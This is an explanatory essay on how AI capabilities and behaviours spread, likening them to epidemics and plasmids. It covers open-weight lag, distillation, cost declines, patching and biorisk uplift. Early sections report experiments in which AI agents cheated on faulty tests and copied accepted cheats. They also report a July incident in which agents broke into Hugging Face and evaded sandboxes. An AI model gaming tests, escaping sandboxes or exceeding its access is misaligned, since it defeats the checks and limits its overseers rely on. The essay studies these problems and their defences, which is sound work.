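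When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The cheaters in the first experiment all wrote their own code, so they had picked up an idea and not just copied a file.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the record shows them a method that passes when honest code doesn't. The second reason could explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

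To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, when honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

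Some of this cheating arose without contagion. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, and at most six of them, about 3%, could see the planted cheater. So most of the 11% must have started cheating without having seen anyone do it. Vaid acknowledges that some did. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, which suggests a reason. The experiments in which otherwise identical agents saw different records are stronger evidence of imitation than the comparison between neighbours, because in those experiments the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

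The spread of cheating also depended heavily on the task and the model. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the networks. About 80% of the study's agents used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, was much more likely to copy cheats than GPT-5.5.

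Agents also lost the habit of cheating far more easily than patients recover from an infection. Agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if they had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so the habit existed only in what an agent had read during its current session. Restarting an agent may remove the habit, if the new session doesn't read the same record. Vaid did not test whether deleting cheats from the record would stop the spread.

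Subtler influences can spread too. *Thought Virus* found that a bias introduced into one agent spread through a network of six, weakening along the way but not disappearing. A virus doesn't normally weaken just by passing from person to person. Some messages prompt agents to pass them on, but *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that these failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them.

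### A closer comparison: plasmids

Chassang instead compares this kind of spread to the way bacteria share plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. Bacteria inherit genes when they divide, but they can also pick up plasmids from other bacteria, sometimes of a different species. Plasmids are an important reason why antibiotic resistance spreads. Similarly, a useful trick can pass between AI agents in a message or a file, even if the agents run on unrelated models.

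This fits the July incident better than an epidemic of copied AIs does, because information spread between the agents, rather than copies of them. Antibiotic doses too low to stop bacteria favour the resistant ones, and Chassang argues that an agent can similarly learn to get around safeguards that are too weak to contain it. One concern after a breakout is therefore what the agent learned, which may survive in files after the agent has gone, as login keys did in July.

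Chassang also explains that the comparison is limited because AI agents can plan ahead. A bacterium doesn't choose which neighbour receives a plasmid or consider how a doctor will respond. In July, for example, one agent reasoned that it should build a way to delegate work instead of doing everything itself.

Chassang prefers to compare agents that behave like this to insurgents, small groups that survive by hiding in a much larger population. Governments fighting an insurgency depend on civilians to report what they see, so Chassang suggests training agents to recognise and report misconduct by other agents. Vaid's results partly support this. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. Early warnings worked much better. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated when the warning came before the record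 had labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted it.

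## Would locking up every model stop its capabilities from spreading?

Nobody will catch smallpox from the world's declared stocks of the virus as long as they stay in their two laboratories. But even if an AI company guarded its weights just as well and kept every agent in its sandbox, a rival could still produce a model with the same abilities a few months later.

Biology has a partial parallel. In 2002 researchers announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus, so locking up the samples doesn't always stop others from making a virus. But they needed the virus's complete sequence, which is comparable to a model's weights. Developers can reproduce an AI capability without the original model's weights, and the new model will have different weights and often a different design. The ferret experiments with bird flu are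 a closer parallel, because two teams separately achieved the same result. Such duplication is very common in AI but rare in virology, where it takes specialist laboratories.

### How rivals rebuild a capability

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched it. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, treats this as the usual pattern. Adler thinks there is very little "secret sauce" left and that models improve fairly reliably as developers add data and chips, so once one company has a new ability, a handful of others can often match it within months.

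Much of the knowledge needed to build capable models is already public. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Companies now keep many of their methods secret, but an idea is harder to guard than a model file of a terabyte or more. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said that a valuable insight about training may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often take such insights with them when they change jobs. Thieves can also take them. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and copied information about how the company develops its technology.

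Even the news that something works is useful to a rival. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and another runner did it within seven weeks. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, suggests that a breakthrough similarly encourages other AI developers to put effort into an approach they might otherwise have considered too risky. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes using several times less computing power.

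Epoch AI doubts that copying lets a follower take the lead. The follower has to work out what the leader did and then train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their work. Keeping the lead matters a great deal in a commercial race, but it is less reassuring if the ability is dangerous, since other companies can still acquire it six months later.

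### What distillation can copy

A rival can also learn from a finished model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation is legal, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

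A distilled model learns some skills much better than others. Epoch AI compared R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its answers. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on an advanced science test, while R1 scored 97% and 72%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science, where guessing would score about 25%. Distillation can therefore be a cheap way to get one narrow skill, which is worrying if that skill is dangerous.

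In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. When Anthropic released a new version during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Toner notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attempts.

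In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators. It said that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to extract 28 million Claude responses between 22 April and 5 June, eWeek reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That averages about 25 responses per account per day, so individual accounts may not have looked unusual. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers get around this by running large networks of accounts and replacing any that Anthropic bans.

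American export controls cover chips and can cover software, but they don't stop a foreign company from asking a model questions through an API, the connection a customer's software uses to send requests to the model. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, says in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." A bill in Congress would extend the controls to some uses of American technology through the cloud.

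Sources disagree about how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on it. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering and data. All of them have an interest in the answer. Toner, who has less of one, thinks distillation helps but is unlikely to be the main factor, since it can supply training data but can't copy a whole model. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers.

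Anthropic's counts show that companies tried hard to distil Claude, but they don't measure how much it helped. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, or 1% of the total. Yet when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it chose DeepSeek's V4-Pro as one of them. DeepSeek may have collected answers that Anthropic did not notice, or used other companies' models.

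Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less computing. Developers trying to catch up have roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing, so distillation would close part of the gap but probably not all of it. It also can't replace reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training through which models learn to reason in many different settings.

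This is the only route that a company could close by locking up its model so that nobody outside could ask it questions. But the company would also lose its customers, and its rivals would still have their own researchers, the published methods and the knowledge that such a model can be built.

### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The distinction matters because a dangerous ability remains dangerous even when someone else has a better one.

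Frontier AI keeps getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. But once somebody has reached a given level of capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

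Toner imagines nuclear weapons developing in the same way, with a bomb needing less uranium and less enrichment each year. At first inspectors would only have to watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Toner expects a permanent ban on a fixed AI capability to similarly become more invasive and less effective, and would rather use the time before the capability spreads, the "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

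Estimates of how fast costs fall measure different things. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI found that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at five- to tenfold a year.

These averages hide big differences. Epoch AI reports that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, while a 13-fold fall each year would give only about 47-fold over 18 months. AISI also found a large fall in cost on hacking tasks that two models always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. These tasks are probably the easier ones, though, and V4-Pro did worse on long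 simulated attacks.

The price of using a model affects how many people can afford a capability that somebody already offers, but it doesn't show what a rival would have to spend to build that capability. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much computing it takes to train a model to a given level, is a better guide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that reaching the same level takes about a sixth as much computing each year as it did the year before.

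Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears. If the cost falls sixfold a year, then after t years it is:

cost = $100 million / 6^t

The table compares this with a slower fall of threefold a year.

| Years after the first training | Falling sixfold a year | Falling threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 million | $33 million |
| 2 | $2.8 million | $11 million |
| 3 | $460,000 | $3.7 million |

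At the faster rate, a small start-up can afford a capability after three years that only a large company could afford at first. At the slower rate, it would still cost eight times as much by then.

The calculation assumes that computing is the only cost, that chip prices stay the same, that the rate of improvement is constant, and that every developer learns of each improvement immediately. Cheaper chips or distillation would make the cost fall faster. But companies keep some improvements secret, and other improvements, such as the transformer, save more on very large training runs than on small ones. The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy ideas from the leaders.

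Most people who might misuse a capability will never need to train a model themselves. They only need one developer that can afford the training to publish the weights. For them, the more important number is how long an open-weight model takes to catch up.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Raschka measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored as high as the open model on an index of benchmarks. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

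Other groups have tested hacking separately, including CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several further estimates.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmarks, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general abilities | About 6 months |
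| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

(GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and GLM-5.3 are Chinese open-weight models.)

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But it warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the big jump that closed models made in April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which a closed model widens the gap and other developers then work out how to copy the advance. Estimates of the gap will therefore be larger just before an open release than just after it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

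Some observers think the gap is widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), notes that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on one widely used index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Part of that difference comes from a change to the index in late October. On the previous version, the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world.

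Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it includes more realistic engineering and scientific work and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. If so, estimates based on older tests may overrate open models. This is plausible because, according to Epoch AI, distilled models may do well on the particular tests their developers targeted and less well elsewhere.

A lag in months also doesn't show how far behind a model is in ability. Epoch AI's four-month gap was about as large as the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress speeds up, an open model that stays four months behind will fall further behind in ability. All these estimates also count from when a closed model goes on sale, but its developer may have been using it privately for some time, so defenders inside the company may get more warning than the estimated lag.

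A model several months behind the most capable ones can still be dangerous. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, they publish the repair before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What still slows a rival down

Limited access to computing power is probably the biggest obstacle to the spread of capabilities. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI. Reuters reported that the US government said in November 2026 that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

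If the computing needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing can reach the same result after ln(10)/ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months. The measured lag is only three to seven months. Copying, distillation and the followers' own ideas presumably account for much of the difference, but companies also divide their computing in different ways, so this is only a rough plausibility check.

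Chip controls are much better suited to limiting who can reach the frontier than to containing a fixed level of capability. Toner considers them useless for preventing somebody from setting up eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

The need for skilled researchers and good training data also slows rivals down. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Good training data is expensive because companies pay experts to write examples and judge answers for much of it. But the data can leak. In April 2026, Toner reported that hackers had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies.

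None of these obstacles stops someone from using a model that another developer has published, but using a model is different from being able to build its successor. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the writer Scott Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open, made around 2016. He and others then expected AI to consist of clever algorithms that could leak, in which case anyone with a copy might have become a frontier developer. Progress turned out to depend on enormous amounts of computing, so people who download an open model can't improve on it.

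People who download a model can improve particular skills by fine-tuning it or giving it a better harness, as Aisle did to match Mythos, but they can't easily train the next generation of frontier models. The spread of open models therefore gives many more people the previous generation's capabilities without creating many more companies that can produce new ones.

### What happens if one company slows down

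On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay is meant to improve security and alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but its smaller-scale research continues.

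In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. That is only about 5 to 7% of the length of Anthropic's delay. Nobody can check this forecast against a world in which Anthropic did not wait, but one would expect a small effect when OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers carry on as before.

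The delay may still be worthwhile for the reasons Amodei gave. Better security makes it harder to steal Anthropic's next model, and better alignment makes that model less likely to break out of a sandbox, whatever competitors do.

If all the leading American companies slowed down together, dangerous capabilities would presumably arrive later by more than a few days. How much later depends partly on how much Chinese companies gain from distillation, which is disputed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish abilities that Chinese companies develop with their own chips, talent and data from those they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. Chinese companies will slow down too if they depend mostly on American models, but they will use the slowdown to catch up if they depend mostly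 on their own work. The current lag of a few months fits either explanation, so it can't show how long a joint slowdown would delay dangerous capabilities.

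## Does the spread of AI models protect people as well as endanger them?

A few months after a leading company builds a capable model, anyone can usually download one that is nearly as good. People download these models because they want them, and most of those people are better off as a result. The spread of a disease, by contrast, is itself harmful. SARS made people ill, so health officials who counted cases were also counting victims.

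### What changes when people want the thing that spreads

Stopping open-weight models from spreading means losing considerable benefits, whereas ending an outbreak means losing hardly any. A hospital or a small company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, adapt it, keep its records private and avoid paying a frontier company for every request. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and first signed by 25 organisations, adds that open models strengthen competition and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

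Users also resist control of AI models, often because they want what a safety rule would take away. Some people broke quarantine rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they wanted to leave the house, not to keep the virus. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Some of this demand is criminal. Casper reports that people who make sexual images of children favour open models because no one is likely to moderate what they do on their own machines. Some of it comes from legitimate work. In July 2026 SC Media quoted Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, who still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refused to analyse attack code.

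Finally, the number of copies of a model is a poor guide to the damage it does. In an epidemic, officials can estimate deaths fairly well by multiplying infections by the share of patients who die, but models have no such fixed rate of harm. A criminal gang may do a lot of harm with a single copy, while a million more downloads by students and accountants may do none.

### From a model to harm

A virus can make its host ill whatever the host intends, whereas a model supplies only part of what an attack requires. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) sets out the stages of a biological attack, which fails if any one of them fails. Somebody has to want to do harm and choose a biological means of doing it. That person then needs the right information, the skill and materials to make a living organism from it, and a way to release it.

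Peppin and colleagues criticized researchers for studying mostly the information stage. The studies that compared models with ordinary internet access had found no statistically significant advantage for the models. Those studies tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the finding is out of date, but an attacker must still get through every stage. If a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of finding the right information and a 1% chance of getting through everything else, a perfect source of information would raise the chance of success only from 0.5% to 1%. A model that also helped with the laboratory work could raise it much more.

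People with the skills to make biological weapons rarely have the motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related sciences every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Capable groups can also fail when they try to release a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent, a chemical weapon, and released it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The attack killed 14 people, and might have killed far more if the cult had not handled the release badly.

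Hacking takes fewer steps than a biological attack. An attacker still needs a motive and a target, but almost everything else happens on a computer, where a model can do the work itself. GLM-5.3, for example, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. An open release is therefore likely to lead to harm sooner in hacking than in biology, although a typical hack does far less damage than a pandemic would.

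### How much models help beginners in biology

Researchers call the improvement a model gives its user "uplift". Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much uplift large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, gave beginners. Their results differed widely.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with 57 participants.

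In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners spend eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting tasks that stand in for making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals can't explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

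With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. People with models did get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice. Another is that the models frequently gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* when they reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. Only 29 of the 77 people with models used suitable materials and a suitable method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. That rate probably overstates how often people would succeed with models that gave better advice, since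 those who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. But the 2026 models that the researchers tested no longer made several of the mistakes, so the 2025 trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience to keep people safe.

There is less evidence about open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, describes a trial in which 20 beginners wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, without doing any laboratory work. Those who used the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 6.6, and those who used Beam averaged 0.4, but one unusual participant had a large influence on the averages and the difference was not statistically significant. The developer concluded that neither model gives beginners material help.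 This is weak reassurance, because a trial with 20 people can miss a real effect.

Beginners may also be less of a worry than people who already have training, such as a disgruntled researcher. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer held this view. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for worrying biological research, and according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, all five involved scientists. Anthropic could find these cases because the conversations took place on its own service, but no company will see similar conversations with a downloaded model.

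### How an open model helped Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate what they had done by using frontier models through their developers' commercial services. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' filters blocked because they couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from one planning it.

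Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. Agents based on the model reconstructed the timeline of the attack, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimated that the agents did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company.

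Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool it needed to defend itself. Sherman also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face's account credits AI-assisted monitoring and does not name the model. GLM-5.2's confirmed role was in the investigation.

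The case is good evidence that defenders need models that will analyse attack code, but weaker evidence that those models must be open to everyone. By May, Anthropic had begun a programme that lifts some restrictions for security professionals after checking who they are. Such a programme could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had enrolled beforehand, though it would not have kept the data in-house. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other companies to choose a capable model and prepare it before they are attacked.

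Open models also have more routine uses in defence. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists sorting through possible flaws, drafting repairs and examining private code that a company can't send to an outside service. A cheap model may save less than it seems to, because people have more checking to do if it raises many false alarms.

### Is a patch like a vaccine?

A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. Like a vaccine, it protects a potential victim before an attack, and it works only for those who get it. People have to write and install each patch, although a company can copy a finished one to millions of machines at almost no cost.

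Writing patches has become a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme that gave about 50 organisations access to the unreleased Mythos model. In roughly a month, they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic also searched open-source programs, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

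Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few flaws had been fixed and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic reasonably explained that many of the reports were recent and that companies normally keep flaws secret until users have had time to update, but outsiders could not check its other explanations. Repairs come much faster where an organisation controls its own code. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in a single version of Firefox.

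Even if AI improves attackers and defenders equally, the balance between them can change. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) works out when this happens, using the same kind of mathematics that describes epidemics. In its starting example, attacks grow at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at 0.20. Both defensive rates are faster than the attacks, so the expected total number of successful exploits is finite, at 34. Doubling the capability of both sides raises the attackers' growth to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20. Discovery is now slower than the attacks, and the expected total has no limit. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how one slow step can cancel out improvements in all the others.

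One difference between vaccination and patching is that vaccination more reliably protects those who go without it. A disease with an R0 of 3 stops growing once more than two-thirds (1 − 1/3) of the population is immune, because each patient then infects fewer than one other person on average. Patching that share of all computers could stop a worm in the same way if the worm had to pass from one machine to the next. But an attacker who can reach every machine over the internet doesn't need a chain of infections and can target the unpatched machines directly.

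The other is that attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Publishing a vaccine gives a virus no such help. Users therefore have to install a patch before attackers use it to find and exploit the flaw, and a capable open model makes the attackers faster.

Defence is slower still in biology, because a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to one person at a time. Amodei argues that capable models might help someone make a new virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence of how long defence takes. In *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, Richard Ngo accepts that infrastructure defences may keep up with attackers, but describes human bodies as a "roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface".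 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions one study that found attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

### Who gains most when a model becomes public

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming the same of AI research. The balance depends on whether a good defence is possible and whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway.

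Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the second condition into a calculation. If a developer keeps a model private, other people can still steal it, distil it or wait for a rival's version. If a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, the chance that it has one after t years is:

chance = 1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's starting example gives sophisticated attackers a λ of 0.95 and ordinary defenders a λ of 0.70. Opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a free model but wouldn't work to get one, have a λ close to zero. The table gives the position after one year.

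| Group | Has a substitute if the model stays private | Extra access if the developer publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0% | about 100 percentage points |

Withholding the model delays these defenders more than it delays a hostile government or a well-funded gang, which supports openness. But publication makes the biggest difference to opportunistic attackers. The rates are assumptions, and when Commey compared four policies, from access controlled by the developer to open weights with minimal restrictions, any of them could be best depending on the values chosen.

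The answer probably also differs between fields. Millions of people maintain software, and no AI company could vet them all, so wide access may help defence a lot. Far fewer organisations make vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA. An AI company could give each of them access individually, so open release would add much less.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

The July letter appeared while some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Microsoft led it, and its first signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. Many of them profit from open models. Google and OpenAI depend on selling access to closed ones, but they also joined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

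The signatories concede that open models carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and if everyone relies on a few providers, one failure can affect all their users.

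They compare this with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it. The comparison works for accidental faults in a model, such as a tendency to produce insecure code, but less well for dangerous abilities. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers can fix it and users have good reason to install the new version, but someone who wants to use a model for hacking has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

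Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. Such a ban on American businesses would not address his security concerns, he wrote, because the people likely to misuse a model are mostly not legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter mainly over the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, a question he thought tests should settle. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

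The two sides agree on more than the argument in July suggested. Neither wants a general ban, and both accept that published weights cannot be recalled. They would clash over a model that failed a compulsory test. Such a test achieves little unless developers must keep any failing model private, which for an open-weight developer amounts to a ban on releasing that model.

### What an open release might cost in lives

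In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a June 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year, in expectation, than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability.

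"In expectation" means an average over possible futures. In most years nobody would die, but there would be a small chance of a catastrophe. Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks open release would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would give 30 million × 0.001, or 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than COVID-19. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. It also depends on how many reasonably competent people would try, and on defences staying much as they were in 2025. Greenblatt expects better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability.

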